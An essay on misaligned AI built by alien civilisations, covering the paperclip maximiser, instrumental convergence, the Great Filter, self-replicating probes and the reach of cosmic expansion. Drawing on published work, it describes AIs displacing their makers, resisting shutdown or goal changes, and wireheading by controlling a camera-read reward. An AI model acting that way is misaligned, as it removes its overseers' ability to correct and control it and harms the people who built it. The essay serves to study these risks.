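# Misaligned AI built by alien civilisations: whether we could see it, whether it could reach us, and what it implies

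## The question and the ideas it rests on

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Most writing on the subject concerns machines that people might build on Earth, but if technological civilisations have arisen elsewhere, some may have built AI and lost control of it. Studying that possibility draws on work in philosophy and computer science about what a very capable machine would do with an arbitrary goal, and on work in astronomy about why we see no sign of other civilisations. These two bodies of work developed separately.

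Suppose a civilisation in a galaxy a billion light years away builds an AI whose goal has no value to anyone else. The AI displaces its makers and begins to spread. It may or may not be able to reach us, and we may not be able to see it coming, because the light now arriving from that galaxy left a billion years ago. If we look at many galaxies and find no sign of such an AI, that is evidence about how often they arise, and perhaps about our own chances with AI. Whatever the AI takes is lost to our descendants, and to any other civilisation that would make better use of it.

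Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so much of this is conjecture. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, calls the subject a neglected risk to humanity and treats it as a thought experiment. He starts from the Copernican principle, the assumption that Earth is not special. On that assumption, if our own development leads to an AI that spreads through the galaxy, we should expect the same to happen elsewhere. This is a weak basis by itself, because we have only one case to generalise from and don't yet know how it will turn out.

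### The paperclip maximiser

The usual example of an AI with a goal useless to anyone else is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that values only the number of paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it to the academic literature in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In his version, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal of a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. The machine resists any attempt to change the goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, so the example included expansion beyond the home planet from the start.

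Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, had used paperclips in the same way on a mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. Bostrom must have written the paper before then, so the dates don't show who thought of the example first. On the wiki of LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this discussion took place, an older entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom, and its successor, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, credits Yudkowsky.

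Bostrom and Yudkowsky also meant different things by the paperclip example. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a failure in which people give the AI a sensible goal, but its internal processes produce a different one that looks arbitrary from outside. The difference matters a good deal for alien AI because, in Yudkowsky's version, aliens could build a paperclip maximiser without asking for paperclips or anything like them.

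Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives a more exact definition. The AI's utility function, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If *N* paperclips ever exist and the *i*-th lasts for *tᵢ* seconds, then

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N

and the AI always picks the action with the highest expected U. Nothing in the sum levels off, so a paperclip made in the ten-billionth galaxy counts for as much as one made at home. Duration counts as well, which gives the AI a reason to hurry and a reason to guard what it has made.

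Paperclips were a deliberately dull choice. According to LessWrong's entry, nobody is likely to build such a machine, and the goal has none of the emotional pull of curing cancer or winning a war. Paperclips stand for a class of goals. Bostrom's other examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi for ever. An AI that took smiles as its measure of human happiness might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In each case the makers would find the result worthless, whatever they had hoped for.

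### Two premises about goals

The example depends on two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*.

Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine could still pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. We might call this man irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, even if moral facts exist and would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly without being able to understand them. Someone who thinks real intelligence includes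 moral insight can use a different word for this planning skill, but a machine that has the skill without the insight is still possible, and it could cross between galaxies.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that alien engineers would often build such a mind. Bostrom does guess that simple goals are easier to build into a machine than human-like values. He also argues that a creature that evolved will probably care about some things we recognise, such as food, injury and offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of them. So we may know less about the final goals of an alien AI than about those of the aliens who built it.

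The other claim, that most final goals give an agent a reason to gather matter and energy, makes up for some of that ignorance. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI of any design would show certain tendencies, including acquiring resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a robot built only to play chess. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess, and a reason to take more computers, because they would improve its game. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that an agent has a reason to acquire resources quickly, because it can use early gains for longer and whoever gets there first can keep others out.

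Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, drops the word "drive". People file tax returns because doing so serves their other ends, he points out, and nobody thinks they have a tax-filing drive. He then carries the argument out to the scale of the cosmos:

1. With mature technology, an AI can turn raw matter and energy into almost anything it has a use for, including computers, backups and defences.
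2. Once it can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the material it finds (the name comes from the mathematician John von Neumann), the price of a large part of the observable universe falls to the price of building and launching one probe that works.
3. At that price, expansion pays even when the extra resources are worth little. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to plan better and to defend the planet. One that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on checking that it really had 32.
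4. The result is roughly a sphere of machinery that grows in all directions at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the remaining galaxies out of reach.

This argument is based on reasoning about rational choice, not on observation. Its conclusion holds for a wide range of goals, but not all of them. An AI that cared only about the contents of its own memory, for instance, might have little reason to leave home. The argument's main attraction is that it relies on very few assumptions about the psychology of aliens, who are unknown to us.

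### The Fermi observation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. His question rests on what is called the Fermi observation, that we see no sign of intelligence beyond Earth. This seems puzzling because intelligence might have arisen in so many places. Naudé cites estimates of about 2 × 10¹⁹ rocky planets around stars like the Sun and another 7 × 10²⁰ around smaller, cooler stars called M-dwarfs, and concludes that the odds that we are alone are almost vanishingly small.

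That conclusion does not follow. Astronomers can estimate the number of planets, but to get the number of civilisations we have to multiply by the chance that a given planet produces one, which nobody knows. If that chance is one in a hundred, the universe is crowded, but if it is one in 10²³, we should expect to be alone. The puzzle therefore needs an argument that doesn't rest only on the number of planets, and the astrophysicist Michael Hart supplied one in 1975.

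*An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) starts from the fact that no beings from space are here now. Hart complained that scientists tend to overlook such facts because they do not come from measurements. He imagined ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light and settle the nearest stars. Each colony would later send out its own ships, and without long pauses between voyages they would spread across most of the Galaxy in about 650,000 years. The Galaxy is some ten thousand times older than that, so a civilisation need not have started early or travelled especially fast to have arrived by now. The absence cannot be explained by supposing that most civilisations stay at home, because a single exception could have settled the Galaxy.

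Hart had settlers in mind, though later accounts often add self-replicating probes to his argument. The physicist Frank Tipler made such probes central in 1980. They remove two of the easier objections, that living creatures would not survive the journey and that no civilisation would have the resources to build so many ships. A civilisation has to build only the first probe, which then makes copies of itself. Tipler concluded that if other intelligent beings existed in the Galaxy, their machines would already be in the solar system, and that since the machines are not there, the beings do not exist. An AI suits this scenario even better than its makers do, because it can travel as the probe's software.

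If we assume a travel speed, we can easily calculate the time needed to cross the Galaxy. The claim that somebody would choose to go is a conjecture about behaviour, although the argument about resources gives it some support. We would know if somebody had built over the Earth or dismantled Jupiter, but we could miss a small outpost in the asteroid belt. The observation therefore rules out only thorough colonisers nearby, and a paperclip maximiser would be one.

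### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, extended the argument from our galaxy to all the others. Ordinary physics explains the appearance of the stars and galaxies we can see well, without assuming that anyone engineered them. By his count there are about a billion trillion (10²¹) stars in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. As far as we can tell, none of them has given rise to a civilisation that spread between galaxies and visibly rebuilt them. Something must make that outcome extremely improbable, and Hanson called it the Great Filter.

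He divided the path into nine steps: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces itself, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and what he called a colonisation explosion. At least one of these must be much harder than it looks. As an illustration, he supposed that the path required about nine improbable steps in biology, as well as the right planet and avoiding self-destruction. If each of these eleven requirements cut the odds by a factor of a hundred on average, the odds of completing the whole path would be one in 10²², low enough to leave 10²¹ stars empty.

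We can't tell from the empty sky how that enormous factor is divided among the steps, but the more probable the steps behind us were, the less probable the steps ahead are. If the filter is early, the improbable part is behind us, because life, complex cells or intelligence almost never arises. Human-stage civilisations, those at about our present level of technology, are then very rare, and ours has no special reason to expect failure. If the filter is late, human-stage civilisations are common but nearly all of them fail before they expand, so we should expect to fail too.

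This is why Bostrom hopes that we find no life on Mars or anywhere else, as Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports. Simple organisms that arose independently would show that the earliest steps are easy, so less of the filter lies behind us. Complex ones would be worse news, because they would show that more of the early steps are easy.

Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lies in biology, where we understand the steps least. He was unconvinced by the idea that advanced civilisations grow wise and give up expanding, because nearly all of them would have to do so, and its proponents gave no reason why they would. He gave more weight to the possibility that travel between the stars is far harder than it looks, which would leave less of a filter to explain.

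The observation also covers only events in our past light cone. If the civilisation a billion light years away launched its first probes 900 million years ago, the light from that event will not reach us for another 100 million years, and our telescopes still show a galaxy in its natural state.

### Four outcomes for a civilisation

We can classify the outcomes for a civilisation at our stage by whether it expands, as in work on the Great Filter, and by who ends up in charge, as in the literature on misaligned AI. Together, these distinctions give four outcomes.

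| Outcome | What becomes of the founders | What it leaves for a distant observer |
|---|---|---|
| It never expands | They live on in their home system | Little or nothing |
| It dies out | They perish, through war or ecological collapse for example, and have no successor | Little or nothing |
| It expands under its founders' values | They or their descendants spread, and shape what they take | Rebuilt stars and galaxies |
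| Its AI displaces it and expands | They lose control and probably die, and the AI spreads in pursuit of its own goal | Rebuilt stars and galaxies |

From another galaxy, an AI that killed its makers and then stayed where it was would look like any civilisation that never expanded.

Extinction by war and extinction by a paperclip maximiser are equally final for the civilisation that dies, but they differ with respect to the Great Filter, which is whatever stops life from spreading visibly through space. War leaves a dead planet, whereas the maximiser goes on to spread through space and so has passed the filter. The LessWrong post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI") concludes from this that AI takeover cannot be what keeps the universe looking empty.

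Telling founders from AI at a distance would be much harder than telling either from an untouched galaxy, because both would want energy and get it from stars. Hanson expected colonists from different origins to vary widely in language, culture and body, but much less in choices that affect how well they compete. An AI with a barren goal could also still produce a varied world. The computer scientist Venkat Arun suggests that paperclip production could give rise to exploration, cooperation, conflict and perhaps even culture as side effects. This is speculation, but it makes it less likely that we could recognise a paperclip maximiser by its monotony.

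Perhaps founders who kept control would leave more stars alone, as parks or out of regard for other life. But a half-converted galaxy might equally be the unfinished work of an AI. An astronomer who found one would know that something had expanded there, but not whether its founders were still alive.

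## How an AI could spread from one star to billions of galaxies

Hart and Tipler argued about a single galaxy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send a self-replicating probe to every galaxy within reach. The nearest large galaxies outside our own group are millions of light years away, but Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that a civilisation able to cross between stars could also cross between galaxies, because the longer trip mostly adds waiting time.

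Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means describing machines that known physics allows and that someone could plausibly build one day, without claiming to know how. They rely mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people can eventually do on purpose anything that happens in nature, such as turning a seed into a tree. The second is that machines can take over any task that people can do. They had a human project in mind, but an alien AI with a star like the Sun would have to take the same steps.

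### Taking a planet apart

The AI first needs power. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and nearly all of it misses the planets. A Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors in orbit around a star, could catch a large share. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building one from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would provide about 4 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. The mirrors could be much thinner.

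Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, so the project has to generate its own power. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. Machines use the power to mine rock, throw it into space and turn it into collectors, which beam back more power for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they catch, that a tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On these assumptions, growth is exponential and Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes the same exponential growth for a swarm launched from Mars. The least certain input in that paper is the energy needed to make one satellite.

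Armstrong and Sandberg worry about heat only in connection with the planet's core, but it may be a problem for the whole job. If mining leaves behind as much heat as the energy used to lift the rock, a body of Mercury's size at 1,000 kelvin would need more than 10,000 years to radiate it away. Thirty-one years therefore looks far too short, unless most of the processing happens in space. The difference hardly matters for an expansion that lasts billions of years. This step relies on ordinary physics, but nobody has mined another planet, let alone with machines that build more machines.

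### The probe and its launcher

Each probe carries a replicator, the part that lands and copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a mass of 30 grams for the replicator, including the AI and its manipulator arms. This falls between two extremes. Robert Freitas designed a replicating probe in 1980 with cautious assumptions, and its replicator would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself. The smallest acorns weigh a gram, and an acorn is a solar-powered machine that builds a large structure and then makes more acorns. Memory would take up little of the 30 grams, because DNA can hold nearly 10²¹ bits per gram. The 30-gram figure rests on an analogy with living things, and nobody has a design for such a machine, so Armstrong and Sandberg also do the calculations for 500 tonnes.

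A rocket that carried its own launch fuel would be too heavy, so the swarm instead powers fixed launchers, such as lasers or coilguns (which push the probe with magnetic fields). Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the energy goes into the probe's motion, but they do not design the launcher. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, Beren (2026), a blogger who says he is not a physicist, estimates that a magnetic launcher would have to be hundreds of times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to bring a probe to 90 per cent of lightspeed. Even then, the probe would have to withstand hundreds of times Earth's gravity.

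An AI might also launch probes using pulsars, which turn their rotation into radiation and streams of particles. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) treats energy as the main obstacle to interstellar travel and studies whether pulsars could accelerate small probes. If so, they would help an AI that had a pulsar nearby but had not yet built a swarm.

### What limits the speed

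A probe can leave its launcher behind, but it has to carry its brakes. If a rocket must shed a speed v, the ratio of its mass at launch to the mass it delivers is

m₀ / m₁ = exp[ artanh(v/c) / u ]

where u is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of the speed of light, c. Armstrong and Sandberg put u at 0.567 for antimatter, 0.084 for nuclear fusion and 0.040 for nuclear fission. Because u sits in an exponent, small differences become enormous. A fission rocket that brings 30 grams to rest from half of lightspeed weighs about 31 tonnes. To stop the same 30 grams from 99 per cent of lightspeed, it would have to weigh more than Jupiter. They therefore match each fuel to a speed it can manage:

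| Launch speed | Brakes | Probe mass | Probes per galaxy | Farthest target, at today's distance | Galaxies reached | Energy | Time for the swarm to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of lightspeed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
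| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours |
| 99% | None | 1 kg | 40 | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 9.0 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes |

The probes without brakes rely on the expansion of the universe, which gradually slows anything that coasts. This takes so long that the probes suit only the most distant galaxies.

The six hours in the paper's title are the time the swarm would need to produce the energy for the launches. To launch all the fusion probes in that time, the AI would have to fire about 70,000 a second. With 500-tonne replicators, the energy needed rises to between 750 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still a very short time on a cosmic scale.

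The braking figures are less certain than the launch figures. Armstrong and Sandberg assume, "somewhat arbitrarily", that the fission rocket extracts 90 per cent of the energy in its fuel, while reactor designs of their day could extract somewhat more than half. At 50 per cent, the same equation gives a probe of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 35. The antimatter row assumes that a factory can make antimatter as efficiently as the launcher throws probes, and nobody knows how to do that. On the other hand, Armstrong and Sandberg leave out magnetic sails, which would brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field without using fuel.

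Dust is the other weak point. At 99 per cent of lightspeed, a speck weighing a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. If the probe can survive nothing bigger, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = exp(d A ρ)

where d is the distance, A the area the probe presents to the front, and ρ the number of dangerous specks per unit of volume. With an area of one square centimetre, R comes to about 31 for the farthest galaxies, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. Such a narrow probe is easier to imagine at 5 kilograms than at 35 tonnes. Thirty-five tonnes of solid uranium, drawn out to that width, would be 18 kilometres long.

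If there were ten times as much dust, the farthest galaxies would need about 10¹⁵ probes each. Armstrong and Sandberg say that even leaving the Local Group (our galaxy and its close neighbours) would become problematic, but by their formula, galaxies within about 400 million light years would still need only two or three probes each.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) compares these limits with several others. Launch energy is a mild limit. An AI that made half its matter into probes, and could convert the other half entirely into energy, could launch them at 87 per cent of lightspeed. At that speed, the thin gas inside a galaxy would hit the front of a probe with about thirty times the power of full sunlight on Earth, which a good shield might handle. Braking and dust usually limit the speed first. A heavier probe can survive bigger specks but needs more fuel to stop, so an AI can't escape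 both limits by changing the probe's size.

Dust is much thicker inside a galaxy than between galaxies, so an AI might need to travel slowly to a staging post outside its galaxy and launch its fast probes from there. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg said that colonising most of the Milky Way from Earth should be straightforward on his assumptions, but that showing this would take much more engineering work. He noted that the dust in the galactic plane is thick enough to block light in some directions.

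### From one galaxy to the next

The replicator lands on an asteroid or a small planet in the new galaxy, copies itself and builds a new swarm. It can then send probes to the galaxy's other stars. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites Tipler's estimate that covering the whole Milky Way would take between 4 million and 300 million years, depending on the speed of the probes. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the choice of propulsion changes the time by a factor of only about a hundred.

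The AI does not have to fill a galaxy before moving on, because one star supplies enough energy to launch the next wave of probes. Relaunching also extends its range, because a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes as the universe expands. Sandberg reports that a probe launched once at half of lightspeed can reach 4 billion light years, but one that stops every billion years and relaunches at that speed can go 86 per cent further. Since volume grows as the cube of distance, that puts more than six times as many galaxies within reach.

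In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), the physicist Jay Olson tested how much all this stopping and rebuilding would slow the frontier. He took the positions of 44,215 galaxies from a large computer simulation of the universe and allowed probes to jump at most 60 million light years at a time. He then found the shortest chain of jumps from a home galaxy to each of the others. On average, the chain was only 1.1 per cent longer than a straight line.

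The stops take almost no time compared with the jumps. A jump of 60 million light years at half of lightspeed lasts 120 million years, so 10,000 years of rebuilding would add less than a hundredth of one per cent. The frontier is therefore a nearly smooth sphere that grows at close to the speed of the probes. This result follows from geometry and a simulated map, and it holds for any replicator that works.

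Armstrong and Sandberg also ran their calculation backwards to count the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. The count is about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light. We don't know whether any of those galaxies ever contained a civilisation.

### Where the expansion has to stop

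Galaxies outside our own group are receding because the space between us and them is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. Even light makes less and less headway against it. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the consequences for travellers. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives the distance that light leaving now could ever cover, measured as distances stand today:

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future ≈ 16.5 billion light years

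Here a(t) is the scale of cosmic distances at time t relative to now. Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, each later year adds less than the one before and the total stays finite. This sphere is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 4.1 billion is lower mainly because they counted only bright galaxies and assumed that probes would coast.

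An AI that sustains a fixed fraction of lightspeed can cover that fraction of the distance light can. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so speed has a large effect on how many galaxies the AI can take. At 80 per cent of lightspeed it could take about half of the 20 billion galaxies that light could reach, at 50 per cent an eighth, and at 10 per cent a thousandth.

An AI would lose little by delaying its expansion, because the reachable universe loses only about three galaxies a year, roughly one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would put 0.02 per cent of it out of reach, waiting 100 million years 2 per cent, and waiting a billion years 20 per cent. An AI that took 10,000 years over its first planet, instead of 31, would lose about two-millionths of its territory. After about 150 billion years nothing could leave the Local Group, so an AI that started here then would be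 limited to the group's 55 galaxies, or whatever they had merged into.

An AI elsewhere may have started spreading long before now, which would let it reach farther. One that set out when the universe was 4.1 billion years old could have reached almost twice as far as one leaving today.

These numbers depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord expects roughly similar limits if dark energy thins out slowly. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit on the number of galaxies an AI could reach. If dark energy grew denser, it would eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and the AI would have less time to spread.

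### An AI as the traveller

A ship with human couples, life support and a factory on board would also count as a self-replicating probe. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that it would weigh thousands of tonnes, and it could not accelerate hard. It would also need power throughout the voyage. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) points out that on a long enough voyage, the energy reserves on board a colony ship become comparable to the energy needed to propel it. A dormant machine avoids most of these problems.

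A misaligned AI would not have much of a speed advantage over founders who kept control of their technology. Olson (2022) notes in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* that nobody needs to send human bodies between galaxies, because a probe could carry the information to rebuild bodies or minds on arrival. Founders who accepted that way of travelling could move as fast as any AI.

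An AI would still have to make sure that its copies went on pursuing its goal, which is a version of the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. The same paper by Olson shows how limited its supervision would be. If the frontier moves at a fraction v of lightspeed, the share of the final territory that can ever send a signal home is 1/(1 + v)³. That is half at 26 per cent of lightspeed and about a sixth at 80 per cent. In the rest of the territory, a copy could change its goals and the original AI would never find out.

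### The case that replication fails

Humans have put spacecraft on paths out of the solar system, as *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) notes, but half of lightspeed is thousands of times faster than any of them. The most ambitious plan, Breakthrough Starshot, aims to send tiny probes to a nearby star at a fifth of lightspeed, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls it technically uncertain. The 2011 study of energy and interstellar missions put the first launches about two centuries away. Such delays wouldn't stop an AI with billions of years ahead of it, so the serious objections are about whether the machines could ever work.

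Copying is the step furthest from anything we can do. Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself, computer chips included, from raw rock. Living cells show that physics allows self-replication, but no living thing grows on a bare asteroid. NASA studied a self-replicating lunar factory in the early 1980s and never built one. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* cites the engineer Alex Ellery's argument that 3D printing, robotics and advances in making electronics are bringing such factories closer. His argument is a reason to expect progress, but it is weak evidence that a 30-gram version is possible.

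Copying errors could also build up until the probes stop working, or the probes could evolve. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites Chyba's warning that they might come to prey on one another. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan leaves little room for this, because probes fly straight to their targets and two or three generations are enough to reach every star. But long flights expose probes to the most dust. An AI that kept to Olson's jumps of 60 million light years would need more than 200 generations to approach the edge of the reachable universe, so it would have to rely on error correction, which Beren also recommends, with many copies of the essential information stored in very hard materials.

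Beren's own doubts are mostly about durability. Armstrong and Sandberg treat the probe as inert for most of the trip. Beren's probe has to look ahead, steer around clumps of matter and find a galaxy that has moved since launch, so its electronics must work for billions of years under constant radiation. He allows 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne of payload, and 100 to 1,000 probes per galaxy. He thinks the probe could repair itself in flight, since it has to carry a factory anyway. Shorter jumps would also help, although even 120 million years is far longer than any machine has run.

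Armstrong and Sandberg reply to such doubts that a limit on technology would have to hold for every species that ever tried to spread. Hart used this kind of argument against the idea that aliens choose to stay at home, but it is much weaker against a physical limit, which would apply to every species automatically. If no machine can keep working for ten million years, no AI anywhere has crossed the wide gaps between groups of galaxies.

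A limit on speed alone would do much less to contain an AI. Ord estimates that a probe could escape the Milky Way from our position at about 0.2 per cent of lightspeed. An AI whose probes never exceeded a tenth of lightspeed could still reach around 20 million galaxies.

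## Which misaligned AIs would expand and which would stop

An AI that can build a working probe still needs a reason to launch it. Most writers find that reason in the instrumental convergence thesis, which some philosophers now dispute. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) does not deny that power would help an agent reach most goals, but he argues that we cannot infer from this that agents will pursue power, let alone pursue it until they have permanently disempowered everyone else. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

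This objection mainly affects estimates of how many civilisations lose control of their AI. An AI that has displaced its makers had no scruples strong enough to prevent that. But it might want only a planet, not a galaxy, so we still need to ask how far it would expand.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a modest version of the thesis. He considers a rational agent with randomly picked goals, and proves that its options often can't be ranked by power unless we know something about those goals. In such cases, we can predict little about what the agent will choose from the fact that power is useful. We can predict more when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that has beaten its makers and faces an empty galaxy is close to that case.

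The most explicit model of an AI taking territory comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions and add up the value that the AI places on the final state *s* of each:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

If Uᵢ, the AI's utility from region *i*, is the same whatever happens there, the AI is indifferent to that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that it still loses nothing by acting there, provided that the work yields at least as many resources as it uses, as building solar panels can. It gains if its best plan for some other region needs the extra resources. An alien AI could therefore dismantle the Earth without caring about it. The model may make expansion look easier than it is, because it assumes that only the final state counts, which makes the AI infinitely patient, and that extra resources can never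 harm it.

### Goals that can be satisfied at home

The paperclip maximiser is the simplest case. It launches probes for the raw material and would do so even if nothing threatened it.

The AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips is less certain to expand. It keeps checking its work only if it wants the highest possible probability of success and checking doesn't require it to give up anything it values. If its makers built it to stop at 99.9 per cent confidence, it stops. Some goals discourage growth, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible. Such goals are possible but rather specific.

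An AI with a local goal may still need protection. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* reports an argument by Sergey Popov that rational AI would see little point in expanding across the Galaxy if the motive were prestige or romance. The reply in the same paper is that a backup is not an empire. Let *p* be the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys everything in the home system, *V* the value of surviving it, and *c* the cost of keeping copies elsewhere. Then copies are worth having if

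pV > c

A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of lightspeed has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a full Dyson swarm would collect in about a tenth of a trillionth of a second. Almost any risk to the home system would justify spending so little energy on a probe.

But the inequality leaves out the danger from the copies. The AI should stay at home if it thinks a distant copy is more likely to change its goals and return as a rival than a catastrophe is to destroy the home system. Backups also don't require much territory. An AI that wanted only to survive might settle a few hundred stars and leave other galaxies alone. One that wanted to protect a particular object on its home planet would need defences around that planet more than it would need distant copies.

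### AIs that tamper with their own reward

Many AI systems learn from a reward, a number that goes up when they do what their designers want. An AI that gains control of the number can raise it without doing anything useful. Researchers call this wireheading, a term that *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. A wireheading AI seems harmless to nearby civilisations, because the number it is trying to raise is inside one machine.

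*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to end up wireheading. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, gives the example of an AI that uses a camera to read a box, which displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The AI doesn't know whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera reads. It tests this by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera, and finds that the reward follows the camera. From then on it tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for ever. More energy always helps it protect the camera, which asteroids, cosmic rays or humans might damage.

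Cohen and Hutter follow this reasoning as far as a fight over all the usable energy on Earth. The same reasoning gives the AI reasons to leave Earth, such as diverting asteroids, finding fuel for when its star dies and spotting rivals early. It would therefore probably launch probes for protection. It is hard to say how many, because once the camera is very safe, taking another galaxy would add almost nothing to its safety but would also take almost no effort. This argument assumes that the AI keeps planning. An AI that stopped planning once its reward reached the maximum would be more like the rats, and would stay where it was until something destroyed it.

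### AIs that discount the future

Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, which means making an agent look only a short way ahead, as one way to prevent wireheading. An AI that cared only about the next hour would never launch a probe, even to protect itself. It would also be unlikely to have displaced its makers, because that takes planning. AIs that have displaced their makers are therefore probably more patient than AIs in general.

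An impatient AI might still spread far. Suppose it wants as much energy as possible but values each year's energy less than the previous year's. Sending a 10-kilogram machine to a star four light years away at a tenth of lightspeed takes about 10¹⁷ joules, assuming fission brakes and a launcher that wastes half its power. If the flight and the building of a swarm of energy collectors take a century, a star like the Sun then yields about 10³⁴ joules a year. The launch is easily worthwhile if the AI values energy 10 per cent less with each year of delay, and it breaks even at about a third less. A copy at the new star then faces the same choice about the next one, so the AI can cross its galaxy in short hops that are each worthwhile on their own.

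Travel between galaxies takes far longer than travel between stars in the same galaxy. The nearest large galaxy to ours is about 2.5 million light years away, so the trip would take five million years at half the speed of light. If an AI discounted future gains by even 0.1 per cent a year, nothing that arrived so late would be worth the launch. Such an AI would fill its own galaxy and stop at the edge, unless stray stars beyond it allowed a series of shorter trips. This assumes a constant discount rate, and nobody knows how an alien AI would weigh the future.

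### AIs that break down

An AI that destroyed its makers and then itself would leave nothing in the sky for us to see. Raiden's LessWrong post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016) suggests that most misaligned AIs might be unstable. An AI's goal might change whenever the AI examined it, contradict itself, or stop making sense once the AI learned more physics. Most such AIs would crash. A few might improve themselves enough to become dangerous without becoming stable, then destroy both their civilisation and themselves. The idea is appealing because any advancing civilisation might build AI, even a peaceful one.

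A commenter, Turchin, replied that an AI could release probes before it failed. If the probes copied themselves without changing, the flaw that ruined the AI might not affect them, and they would keep spreading after it was gone. Raiden answered that an unstable AI might get hold of destructive technology long before it could build such a probe. Any probe would also have to escape the destruction around the failing AI, and a probe intelligent enough to settle other stars might be intelligent enough to fail in the same way.

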